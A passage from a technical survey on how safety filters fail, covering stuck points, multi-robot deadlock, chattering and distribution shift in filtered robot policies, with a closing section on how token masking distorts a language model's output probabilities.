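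Researchers have tried to remove stuck points by changing the quadratic program. Reis and colleagues let the program rotate $V$ as the robot nears the boundary, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the direction straight into the obstacle. In their simulations, the stuck point disappeared and every path shown reached the goal. The change adds an internal variable and a third constraint. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that Reis and colleagues only assume that some command always satisfies all the constraints together. Their own modification doesn't need this assumption. The combined design can also create stuck points in the interior of the safe region, and their modification eliminates all of these, but it eliminates only one type of stuck point on the boundary.

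Another way to avoid stuck points is to choose a safe region that fits the policy. If the region is everything inside one contour line of $V$, the base policy never takes the system out of it, and Mestres and colleagues prove that no stuck points arise. The filter then makes no corrections, so this helps only when such a region fits within the real safety limits.

### Robots that block each other

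When several robots run filters, each robot is an obstacle for the others. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define deadlock as a state in which a robot's filtered command is zero while its base policy still commands motion. They analyse two robots that face each other on a line, each with its goal behind the other.

Suppose the robots must stay at least 1 metre apart, and the filter splits responsibility for avoiding a collision equally between them. With the tuning constant set to 1, each may approach the other at no more than $(d^2-1)/(4d)$ metres per second, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. The limit is 1.2 at 5 metres, about 0.38 at 2 metres, and about 0.05 at 1.1 metres. The base policies command no sideways motion, so the robots slow to a halt facing each other.

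Grover and colleagues prove that the robots deadlock however strongly each one's policy pulls it toward its goal, so giving one robot a more aggressive policy doesn't help. The proof assumes perfect alignment, but three small wheeled robots in their laboratory also deadlocked and stayed stuck until somebody intervened. Since real robots are never perfectly aligned, that deadlock must have survived at least small disturbances.

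A random nudge can free deadlocked robots, but they can deadlock again. Grover and colleagues instead designed controllers that provably take the robots out of deadlock, and demonstrated them on two and three robots. Larger groups are harder to analyse because the number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows combinatorially. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator function that determines when the robots need to resolve a deadlock.

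*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) rules out deadlock in advance. A "yielding matrix" specifies how much each robot gives way to each of the others, which breaks the symmetry without fixing a strict order of priority. But the robots need a larger safety margin, and the guarantee holds only if the matrix and the base policies meet certain conditions. The evidence so far comes from simulations.

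### Circling and running away

A filtered system can also fail without coming to rest, either by repeating a closed loop forever (a *limit cycle*) or by running off to infinity. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that a steep enough linear $\alpha$ rules out limit cycles. If the obstacle is bounded, a steep enough $\alpha$ also keeps a robot that starts within any chosen bounded region from running off to infinity. But a steep $\alpha$ also makes braking later and sharper, because it lets the margin shrink quickly until the boundary is close.

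With three state variables, the first guarantee fails. Mestres and colleagues construct a system that circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle, whatever $\alpha$ is. The disc calculation also applies to this ball and shows that the loop is unstable. A small disturbance sends the system either around the ball or into a trap at its far end. The example therefore proves that filtered systems can have limit cycles, but it isn't evidence that a real machine would stay on this one.

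The more serious danger is that part of the state can grow without bound while the filter keeps the rest within its limits. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can happen because a barrier function often measures only part of the state. The paper calls the unmeasured part the internal state.

A small example shows the mechanism. A machine has a lean $z$ that grows by itself, and a correcting motion $y$ that can counteract it:

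$$\dot z = z + y, \qquad \dot y = u$$

The base policy $u = -3y-4z$ balances the machine. If it starts with $z=2$ and $y=0$, the lean rises to about 2.4 and then dies away, which requires $y$ to fall to about $-2.9$. Suppose a safety filter keeps $y \ge -1$ at all times. Then $\dot z$ is never less than $z-1$, so the lean is at least $1+e^t$ and exceeds 149 after five seconds.

Choi and colleagues explain why. In terms of the margin $h=y+1$, the lean obeys $\dot z = z - 1 + h$, and the filter keeps $h$ non-negative. The margin can therefore only push $z$ upwards, while the machine needs a push downwards. For a barrier to be suitable, they require that non-negative inputs be enough to stabilise the internal state. If this condition holds, along with others such as a limit on how fast the margin may shrink, the whole state stays bounded.

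No filter could have prevented the leaning machine's fall, because every command that obeys the rule from that start lets the machine fall. Mestres and colleagues show that this hazard is general. Any linear system with fewer commands than state variables has at least one safe region within which every controller lets some paths run off to infinity. Choi and colleagues conclude that engineers should check a barrier against their condition before using it and handle the stability of the internal state alongside the safety constraint. This makes the filter less modular, since its designer has to analyse the machine's full dynamics.

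### Chattering

Chattering is a rapid oscillation in which the base policy and the filter repeatedly counteract each other. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) describe how it arises in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. The base policy steers the system towards a boundary until the filter intervenes, sometimes with a command in the opposite direction. Once the system has moved back a little, the policy's commands are safe again, so the filter passes them unchanged and the policy steers towards the boundary once more.

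Oscillation wears out hardware and can also undermine the safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on a model of the machine with a known maximum error. Engineers often estimate that maximum from smoother motions, so the model's error during rapid reversals may exceed it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues work with *predictive* safety filters, the kind that searches at each step for a backup route to a known safe region. The standard version minimises the correction at the next step alone. Theirs minimises a weighted sum of the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

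$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\,\bigl\|\pi(x_j) - u_j\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\pi(x_j)$ is the base policy's expected proposal $j$ steps ahead, $u_j$ is the planned command and $w(j)$ is a weight, set to $0.85^j$. The filter predicts the proposals by running the base policy on its model of the machine.

They tested the filter on a small quadrotor drone. Its base policy, a classical controller, tried to follow a path swinging 1.5 metres to either side, while the constraints allowed only 0.75 metres. With the one-step filter, the drone oscillated near the boundary by 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak. With $M=10$ this fell to 3.6 centimetres. The averages over five flights were as follows:

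| Measure | No filter | $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=5$ | $M=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of commands (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Overall size of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest single correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Steps corrected, out of 497 | – | 76 | 81 | 175 | 194 |

Looking ahead made the corrections smaller overall, but it also raised the intervention rate from 15% to 39% (last row). An engineer who defines "minimal" as intervening rarely would therefore prefer the filter that chatters.

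The researchers also simulated a pole balanced on a cart, where two of the three base policies were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The multi-step filter cut the rate of change of the commands by up to 73%. The one-step filter chattered even though the model in this test was very accurate, so modelling error is not the only cause of chattering. With $M=10$, the multi-step filter took about 60% longer to compute each command. It also works only with a policy that it can run ahead of time, which excludes a human pilot.

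A simpler remedy is to penalise any rapid change in the commands. On the drone, the penalty reduced the rate of change only to 15.86 and corrected 299 of the 497 steps. In simulation, it also altered a fast motion that was safe.

### Filters that fall inactive

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, found that many barrier filters chatter, although they are supposed to slow a system gradually. This happens because in some states the command has no immediate effect on the safety margin. In those states, the barrier condition excludes nothing, and the filter lets through any command the motors can produce.

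One of their examples is a mass on a line with position $p$ and velocity $v$, whose command $u$ is its acceleration. The barrier is $h = 1 - p^2 - 2v^2$, and its rate of change is

$$\dot h = -2pv - 4vu$$

When $v=0$, the command drops out of the filter's constraint. Suppose the mass is at rest on the boundary at $p=-1$, and the base policy always commands $-1$, which pushes it outwards. The filter lets this command through. If the computer updates the command 100 times a second, the mass is outside the safe set one step later, with $h=-0.0003$. It now has outward velocity, so the filter can constrain the command again and requires an acceleration of at least 0.5 inwards. Within a few steps the velocity is back to zero, the filter no longer constrains the command, and the policy's $-1$ goes through again.

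Violations this small may be harmless for a simulated mass, but a filter with a single barrier also chattered and left the safe set on a real quadrotor. Brunke and colleagues show that if a machine has fewer commands than state variables, and those commands act the same way everywhere, any bounded safe set defined by one smooth barrier contains such states. Many systems have commands like this, and the problem can also arise in systems that don't.

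Their remedy is to use several barriers at once, chosen so that at least one is always active. For the mass on a line, they used two barriers, one inactive at a velocity of $-1.27$ and the other at $1.33$. The chattering and the violations disappeared in simulation, and a filter with multiple barriers also kept the quadrotor safe.

Finding a set of compatible barriers is harder than finding a single barrier, and the researchers did it by random sampling. Their proof also needs very fast updates. It held at 10,000 updates a second, but at 100 the extra margin it requires left no permitted command in some states. Without that margin, the filter behaved well at 100 updates a second, but the guarantee no longer applied.

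### Blending instead of switching

A further option is to give up the sharp line between leaving a command alone and correcting it. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, present AutoSafe, which mixes the learned policy's action with that of a fallback policy known to be safe:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{proposed}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

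The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. A sharpness parameter, learned during training, sets how late $\lambda$ rises. When half the margin is left, $\lambda$ is 0.38 at a sharpness of 1 and 0.007 at a sharpness of 10. If a violation is imminent, the fallback takes over completely.

Cao and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks with AutoSafe and with conventional filters. On the quadrotor task, the average return was 740.8 with no violations for AutoSafe, 132.4 with 877 violations for a barrier filter, and 17.5 with 50 violations for a filter that switches abruptly to the fallback. A barrier filter that fits its task should allow no violations, so part of the gap probably reflects a poorly fitting barrier. The switching filter came closer to AutoSafe on the other tasks. It did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, and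 on a four-legged robot each result fell within the other's spread. The barrier filter did far worse on the four-legged robot, with a return of 12.9 and about 17,500 violations, compared with 2,015 and none for AutoSafe. These returns also depend on how well each policy learned under its filter, so they don't isolate the filter's effect on motion.

AutoSafe needs a certified fallback policy, which engineers must derive from a model of the machine. It also changes actions that were already safe, so it is not a least-restrictive filter.

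Blending alone does not prevent stuck points either. Suppose the policy commands 2 metres per second towards a wall and the fallback commands 1 metre per second away from it. At $\lambda = 2/3$ the two commands cancel, and the robot settles at the distance from the wall where $\lambda$ takes that value. This stuck point is inside the safe region, whereas the filters that Mestres and colleagues analysed can create stuck points only on its boundary.

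## When corrections lead a policy into unfamiliar situations

A filter can create stuck points even for a policy that would otherwise reach its goal from anywhere, but few learned policies are that capable. A robot policy trained on human demonstrations is reliable mainly in situations like the demonstrated ones, and a safety filter can move the robot out of them. The policy then has to act in a state that was rare or absent in its training data, and it may act badly even if the correction was small and the new state is safe.

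*Intervention-induced distribution shift* occurs when corrections lead a policy into states that are rare in its training demonstrations. Let $p_0(s)$ be the share of time that the demonstrations spend in state $s$, and $p_S(s)$ the share that the filtered robot spends there. Training makes the policy accurate where $p_0$ is large, but the filtered robot mostly uses it where $p_S$ is large. Each correction changes the next state, so it can move $p_S$ further from $p_0$.

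Suppose a robot arm has learned to follow a straight line from demonstrations that never strayed more than 2 centimetres from it. Inside that band, the policy shrinks any sideways error by a fifth at each step. Outside it, the policy has no data, and its errors happen to grow by a fifth at each step. A filter now pushes the arm sideways by 0.5 centimetres per step to clear an obstacle, so inside the band the error follows

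$$e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + 0.5$$

After seven pushes the arm is 1.98 centimetres off the line, and it returns if the filter stops there. After eight pushes it is 2.08 centimetres off, and ten steps later the error is almost 13 centimetres.

Errors can grow like this without a filter. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly harmless tasks in which even the best learning method's error can exceed its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that compounding appears milder when states and actions are discrete. The robot results may therefore not carry over to language models, where masking a token can leave the model continuing from an unfamiliar prefix. These results concern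 the policy's own mistakes, but a filter's correction also departs from what the demonstrator would have done.

### An obstacle on the demonstrated route

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to make a robot arm put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Each task had 200 demonstrations, in which obstacles were present but never blocked the direct route. In the tests, an obstacle always blocked that route, and a barrier-function filter located it with a depth camera and corrected the arm's movements.

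The robot hit the obstacle in all 80 runs without the filter, but never with it. The table gives the share of the 20 runs in each case in which the robot completed the task, whether or not it hit anything. The last two columns are for policies trained on more varied demonstrations.

| Task and model | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied routes | Filter, avoidance routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
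| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With π0.5, the filter reduced successes from six to one in 20 trials on the sponge task and from nine to one in 20 on the drawer task. If the filter had no effect, a gap as large as six to one would still arise about one time in eleven, and nine to one less than one time in a hundred. With GR00T N1.5, successes barely changed on the sponge task, going from seven to eight, but fell from 14 to eight on the drawer task. With the same filter and demonstrations, π0.5 therefore lost many more successes than GR00T N1.5.

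The drop in success doesn't by itself prove that unfamiliar states caused it, because the filtered robot also had a harder task. It had to go round the obstacle, while the unfiltered robot could collide with it and still complete the task. Better evidence comes from tests in which Huang and colleagues replaced 150 of the 200 ordinary demonstrations with more varied ones. In one version, the demonstrator took curved or offset routes with no obstacle in the way. In the other, the demonstrator went above, left or right of a blocking obstacle. With the filter on, success rose to between 0.65 and 0.90, which shows that going round was feasible and that the ordinary demonstrations had prepared the policy poorly for it.

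The benefit held when Huang and colleagues changed the obstacle's size, type or location from those in the demonstrations. Policies trained on either kind of varied data still beat those trained on ordinary data by at least 0.20 in every setting. They also trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones from the drawer task. This policy closed the drawer in 65% of filtered runs, compared with 5% for a policy trained on ordinary data alone, so the extra experience does not have to come from the same task.

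Huang and colleagues give a short argument for why varied data should help. Let $p_\nu$ be the distribution of states in the varied demonstrations, and suppose it is closer to $p_S$ than $p_0$ is. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is varied, then, with TV for total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl((1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu,\;p_S\bigr) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S) < \mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S)$$

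The mixed data therefore covers the filtered robot's states better. But this assumes $p_S$ is fixed, and a retrained policy proposes different actions, which changes which states the filtered robot visits.

Without the filter, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied routes and in 65% after training on avoidance routes. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. Huang and colleagues conclude that better demonstrations cannot replace the filter. The results also complicate their explanation of the gain. The policy trained on ordinary data never avoided the obstacle unaided, so part of the gain may come from needing fewer corrections rather than coping better after them. Comparing correction sizes across the policies would help separate the two effects.

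### When a filter raises success

Collisions also create unfamiliar situations, so a filter can help a policy finish its task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced the filter design that Huang and colleagues used. They tested it with π0.5 on a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes with obstacles. With the filter, average success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because unfiltered robots knocked over obstacles, which then hid the objects the robots had to pick up.

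On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the arm could avoid an obstacle and still fail the task, for instance because it was now higher than it had usually been in the training data and moved erratically.

Other tests on long tasks had mixed results. When Hu and colleagues let the policy control only the arm's position, not its orientation, the filter raised success on long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar filter on an extended version of the benchmark. On long tasks with a stationary obstacle, success barely changed, going from 58.5% to 60.5% with the obstacle near the target and from 47% to 48% with it in the robot's way. A second filter, which treated every object except the current target as an obstacle, lowered success to 49% and 35% in the same two settings.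 The extra constraints may have caused more corrections, but this filter also had to infer the target from the model's internal activity and could get it wrong.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) tries to reduce the shift by correcting a plan while the model is still generating it. π0.5 produces ten future movements together, starting from random numbers and refining them over ten rounds. After each round, the method predicts the arm's path and makes the smallest change to the whole sequence that keeps the path clear. The next round starts from the corrected sequence, so the model can adjust the rest of the plan to fit.

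This method completed 76.75% of long tasks, compared with 43.75% for Hu and colleagues' filter. English and colleagues attribute the gap to corrections that compound when a robot has to pass the same obstacles repeatedly. But their method also looks ten steps ahead and takes exact obstacle positions from the simulator. The figures for the other filter match Hu and colleagues' published results, for which the filter had to estimate positions from camera data. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of correcting during generation.

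### Braking along the planned path

Another option is to change how fast the robot moves but not where it goes. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call this *path-consistent* filtering. It suits policies that plan several movements at once, and works as follows:

1. The system joins the planned positions into a smooth trajectory that respects the robot's speed and acceleration limits.
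2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it calculates every place that a moving object, such as a person's hand, could reach before the robot has stopped.
3. If the robot could take one more step and still brake safely along its path, it continues. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping motion that passed this check.

The robot therefore stays on the path the policy planned. The real-robot policies received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so stopping alone did not produce unfamiliar inputs.

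In three simulated tasks with a moving ball nearby, the robot's average success rate with braking was 69% when the rule banned all contact while it was moving and 72% when the rule allowed gentle contact. The average was 70% without braking and 4% with a barrier-function filter. A real arm sorting blocks beside a person succeeded 80% of the time with braking and 43% with the barrier filter. Römer and colleagues plotted the arm's positions and found that the barrier filter often pushed it outside the region covered by the demonstrations. Across all their real-robot tests, average success was 80% with braking and 79% without any filter, but the unfiltered robot broke the safety rule 56% of the time.

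Braking works only if the obstacle eventually moves. A robot with a fixed box in its path would stop and stay there. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work. Huang and colleagues point out that braking cannot supply an alternative route, which their own tests required. Some machines also can't pause safely, such as a humanoid in mid-stride.

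### Retraining a humanoid with its filter

A humanoid's *tracker* is a policy that turns a reference motion, such as a recording of a person, into joint commands. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, studied what happens when a barrier-function filter corrects a tracker that trained without one. They identify three mismatches:

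- **Dynamics.** The filter changes how the robot responds to the tracker's commands. In one simulation, a correction to protect the torso was followed by a sharp forward bend and a raised knee, and the hand reached another constraint before the robot had recovered.
- **Objective.** The tracker's reward is for following the reference. If the reference passes through a ball, the tracker keeps reaching into it while the filter holds the hand back, which can cause chattering.
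- **Information.** The tracker has no input that describes obstacles. It makes the same proposal whether a ball is just to the left or just to the right of the hand's path, although a sideways move that helps in one case does harm in the other.

The dynamics mismatch is a case of distribution shift. The other two could persist even if the tracker had trained in every state the filter might produce.

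Their remedy, CoFiT, continues the tracker's training with the filter switched on. It adds inputs that describe the nearest constraint: the current safety margin, how fast that margin is changing, and the numbers in the inequality

$$v^{\top}a + \beta \ge 0$$

which determines which actions $a$ satisfy the constraint. The vector $v$ gives the direction in which a change of action increases safety, and $\beta$ is the margin when the action is zero. The filter already calculates both. CoFiT also gives the tracker a short history of constraints and corrections, and adds penalties for needing correction.

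Mohnot and colleagues compared 29 configurations in simple scenes with spherical obstacles. Supplying only $v$ or only $\beta$ was no better than supplying no constraint information, but supplying both greatly reduced violations. The full description worked better than giving the tracker the exact positions of all obstacles. Adding the history of constraints or the history of corrections reduced violations further. Most of the benefit from the penalties came from a single penalty on the size of the correction.

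They then gave two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, five kinds of further training and tested them in simulated household scenes with the filter always on. Violations can still occur because the filter can relax its constraints when no command satisfies them all, and because its model of the robot is imperfect. Violation time is the share of time the robot spent closer to an obstacle than allowed. Tracking error is the average distance between parts of the robot's body and their reference positions.

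| Further training | TWIST2 violation time | SONIC violation time | TWIST2 tracking error | SONIC tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75% | 20.45% | 4.08 cm | 7.11 cm |
| With the filter | 19.31% | 14.20% | 3.77 cm | 12.63 cm |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.48% | 13.38% | 5.45 cm | 13.57 cm |
| With the filter and constraint inputs | 5.01% | 12.40% | 3.54 cm | 12.53 cm |
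| CoFiT | 1.71% | 11.27% | 4.33 cm | 13.07 cm |

Training with the filter on, with no other change, produced about two thirds of CoFiT's reduction in violation time for SONIC, but only a fifth for TWIST2. Adapting to the filter was therefore not enough for TWIST2, which improved most when it received information about the constraints.

Mohnot and colleagues tested CoFiT on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, using a reaching motion that led into a safety zone around a basketball. The baseline was further training without the filter. They ran ten trials of each method with each of two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, and kept the filter on in every trial. With TWIST2, operators had to stop five baseline trials because the robot was thrashing violently, but no CoFiT trials. Average violation time fell from 46.85% to 8.13% with CoFiT. With SONIC, no trials had to be stopped, and violation time fell from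 7.64% to 5.24%. The hardware trials did not include the intermediate treatments, so they don't show which part of CoFiT steadied the robot.

Tracking accuracy fell, mainly for SONIC, whose error on the real robot rose from 5.45 to 12.17 centimetres. In simulation, nearly all of SONIC's loss of accuracy appeared after training with the filter alone, so the added inputs and penalties are not the main cause. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC suffers because it has no input for its position in the room, but they have not tested this. TWIST2 has that input, and its error on the real robot fell from 9.38 to 7.55 centimetres. Some loss of accuracy is intended, because a robot that followed the reference exactly would enter the safety zone.

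### Constraints other than a blocked path

Most of this evidence comes from robots avoiding obstacles, and results for other constraints vary. Römer and colleagues also limited how hard a robot could hit a person while it took a block from a moving hand or put a fork into a model of a mouth. Braking to enforce this limit changed the success rate by no more than three percentage points.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested simulated robots under rules against tilting a carried object too far, pressing too hard or pushing other objects. When the policy's plan would break a rule, the override simulated 15 other plans sampled from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If they all broke a rule, it could also lift the arm. On the standard and modified versions of the main benchmark, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. The largest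 drop in success rate was from 88% to 83%, and the other changes were within three points.

The shift may have stayed small because, with π0.5, the override replaced the policy's plan at fewer than 5% of decisions, often with another of the policy's own plans. But the method relied on an exact copy of the simulated world and took 5 to 8 seconds on average to find a replacement, which is too slow for a real robot.

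In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. With a filter that switched to a fallback policy whenever it predicted a spill, the arm completed the task safely in 38% of runs. In the paper's illustrated example, this filter prevented the spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. With a filter that made small, smooth corrections, the rate was 80%. The second filter also had better safety estimates, so the gentler corrections may not account for the whole gain.

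A filter can also lower the success rate of a base policy that has no training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) combined scripted controllers with filters that enforced written rules, such as which objects to avoid. In a simulated pick-and-place task, success fell from 100% without a filter to between 40% and 62% with one. In a wiping task, it fell from 62% to at most 15%. Gaps in training data cannot explain these losses, so a lower success rate under a filter is not in itself evidence of distribution shift.

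A learned filter can also end up in unfamiliar situations. Nakamura and colleagues found that earlier filters had learned to estimate safety mostly from the fallback policy's actions, so their estimates for the base policy's actions were unreliable. They improved the estimates by including both policies' actions in the training data. In a block-stacking task, Tabbara and colleagues' filter sometimes moved the arm partly or wholly out of the main camera's view, so it had to estimate safety without a full view of the arm.

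## How token masking changes a language model's output probabilities

Correcting a robot's command changes the states from which its policy must continue. Similarly, a token mask changes the text from which a language model must continue. The effect on text can be calculated exactly because the model assigns a probability to every possible output. The mask makes the smallest possible change to each token's distribution, but usually not to the distribution of whole texts.

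### The correct next-token rule

The target is the conditional distribution $p_C$ from the discussion of minimality, now over complete texts. It is the model's distribution $p$ restricted to the set $C$ of valid texts and divided by their total probability $p(C)$. Among distributions that assign probability only to valid texts, $p_C$ is the closest to $p$ in KL divergence, and it preserves the relative odds of any two valid texts.

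A decoder writes one token at a time, so it needs the target's probability for the next token. Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ a candidate token, and $F(x)$ the chance that the model, continuing freely from $x$, ends up with a valid text. The valid texts that begin with $x$ have a total probability of $p(x)F(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the opening $x$. Dividing the total for $xy$ by the total for $x$ gives

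$$p_C(y \mid x) = \frac{p(xy)\,F(xy)}{p(x)\,F(x)} = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{F(xy)}{F(x)}$$

Since $F(x)$ is the same for every candidate, the rule multiplies each token's probability by $F(xy)$ and then rescales. A token mask replaces $F(xy)$ with 1 if $xy$ has any valid completion, and with 0 otherwise. A token that almost always leads to a valid text therefore gets the same weight as one that almost never does.

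Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, derived this rule and called $F$ the "expected future grammaticality". Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that computing $F$ exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars, the kind that describes the syntax of most programming languages. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the valid strings of a given length, which has no known fast general method. Computing $F$ is this hard even for a model that gives each token a fixed probability regardless of context. A mask needs only a yes-or-no answer about each token, which takes much less computation.

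### Five binary digits

Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grammar for five-digit binary strings. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must be all zeros, so there are $16 + 1 = 17$ valid strings. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through this example with a uniform model, which gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of $1/32$. The target then gives each valid string a probability of $1/17$.

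The mask allows both digits at the first step, so it starts with 0 half the time. Every later digit must then be 0, which gives

$$q(00000) = \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = \tfrac12$$

Each string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of $1/32$. The KL divergences from the model, in bits, are

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{1/2}{1/32} + 16 \times \tfrac{1}{32}\log_2\frac{1/32}{1/32} = \tfrac12 \times 4 + 0 = 2$$

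$$\mathrm{KL}(p_C\,\|\,p) = 17 \times \tfrac{1}{17}\log_2\frac{1/17}{1/32} = \log_2\tfrac{32}{17} \approx 0.91$$

The mask's total is higher because of the later digits. It changes nothing at the first digit, which adds 0 bits, but half of its strings then have four forced digits. Each forced digit adds 1 bit, for an average of 2 bits across all its strings. The target starts with 0 only once in 17 times. This adds about 0.68 bits at the first digit, but the four forced digits then add an average of only $4/17 \approx 0.24$ bits. The target's larger change at the start avoids much larger changes later, but a rule that minimises the change at each step separately cannot take this into account.

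The next-token rule gives the same answer. Every continuation from 1 is valid, so $F(1) = 1$, but only one of the 16 continuations from 0 is valid, so $F(0) = 1/16$. Multiplying each by the model's probability of $1/2$ gives weights of $1/32$ for 0 and $1/2$ for 1. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of $1/17$ and $16/17$.

Park and colleagues also tried the grammar on a real model and asked it for a binary string ending in 1. The model produced one about 90% of the time without the mask, but with the mask only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because so many were 00000.

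### How improbable texts gain

If the allowed tokens have total probabilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at the successive steps of a valid text $w$, then the mask's rescaling gives

$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}, \qquad \frac{q(w)}{p_C(w)} = \frac{p(C)}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

The more probability the mask discards while the model generates a text, the more it amplifies that text. For 00000, the product of the totals is $1/16$, so this string is 8.5 times as likely under the mask as under the target.

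The effect can be far larger in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model complete a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that computes the rank of a matrix. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which PyTorch 2.0 no longer accepts, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a valid function that does something else. The mask allowed `matrix_` because `matrix_power` starts with it. The model then assigned 99.59% to `rank`, which the mask blocked, and most of the rest to `power`. Masking therefore raised the probability of the wrong function, `matrix_power`, from 0.20% to 57.70%.

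The model had already generated an opening whose likely continuation was forbidden, and masking cannot change earlier tokens. The same problem occurs within words. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked a model for texts that avoid a given vowel, and masked every token containing it. When the vowel was "i", the model's instructions for tying a tie included the word "necktube" and gave measurements in "unches".

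Even a simple constraint can cause a large distortion. Nie and colleagues considered strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, from a source that produces a one 70% of the time. Masking leaves that rate unchanged until the string contains 15 ones, then forces every remaining digit to be zero. In the target distribution, the ones are spread across the string, and the first digit is a one only 48% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.91, where 1 would mean no overlap.

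Nie and colleagues also examine speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them. They prove that combining it with a mask produces the same output distribution as masking alone, so it leaves the distortion unchanged.

### Learning from earlier samples

The simplest way to sample from the target is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid text. This is exact, but takes $1/p(C)$ attempts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a model for test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 fit the required grammar.

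Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with an ordinary masked sample and uses each sample to improve its estimates of $F$. At first, it assumes $F=1$ for every opening that can lead to a valid text. After each sample, it works backwards from the end of the text and updates the estimate $\hat F$ for each opening:

$$\hat F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\hat F(xy)$$

with $\hat F = 0$ for forbidden tokens. In the binary example, one sample of 00000 lowers the estimate for the opening 0 from 1 to $1/16$, which is exactly right. The next sample then starts with 0 with probability $1/17$. But if the first sample starts with 1, there is nothing to correct, and the next one still starts with 0 half the time.

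Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows. They don't establish how many samples this takes, and the first sample is no better than one drawn with a plain mask.

They drew 2,000 samples per problem. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69 correct programs, while masking produced 363 because its bias happened to favour the most likely outcome. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples of their SQLite scripts were further from the target than masked samples.

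### Going back after an error

Suppose a model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and AA is forbidden. The target distribution, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on avoiding AA, gives the other three texts $1/3$ each, but masking A after a first A gives AB $1/2$. When an error occurs, Melcer and colleagues' method, AprAD, goes back only part of the way through the generated text.

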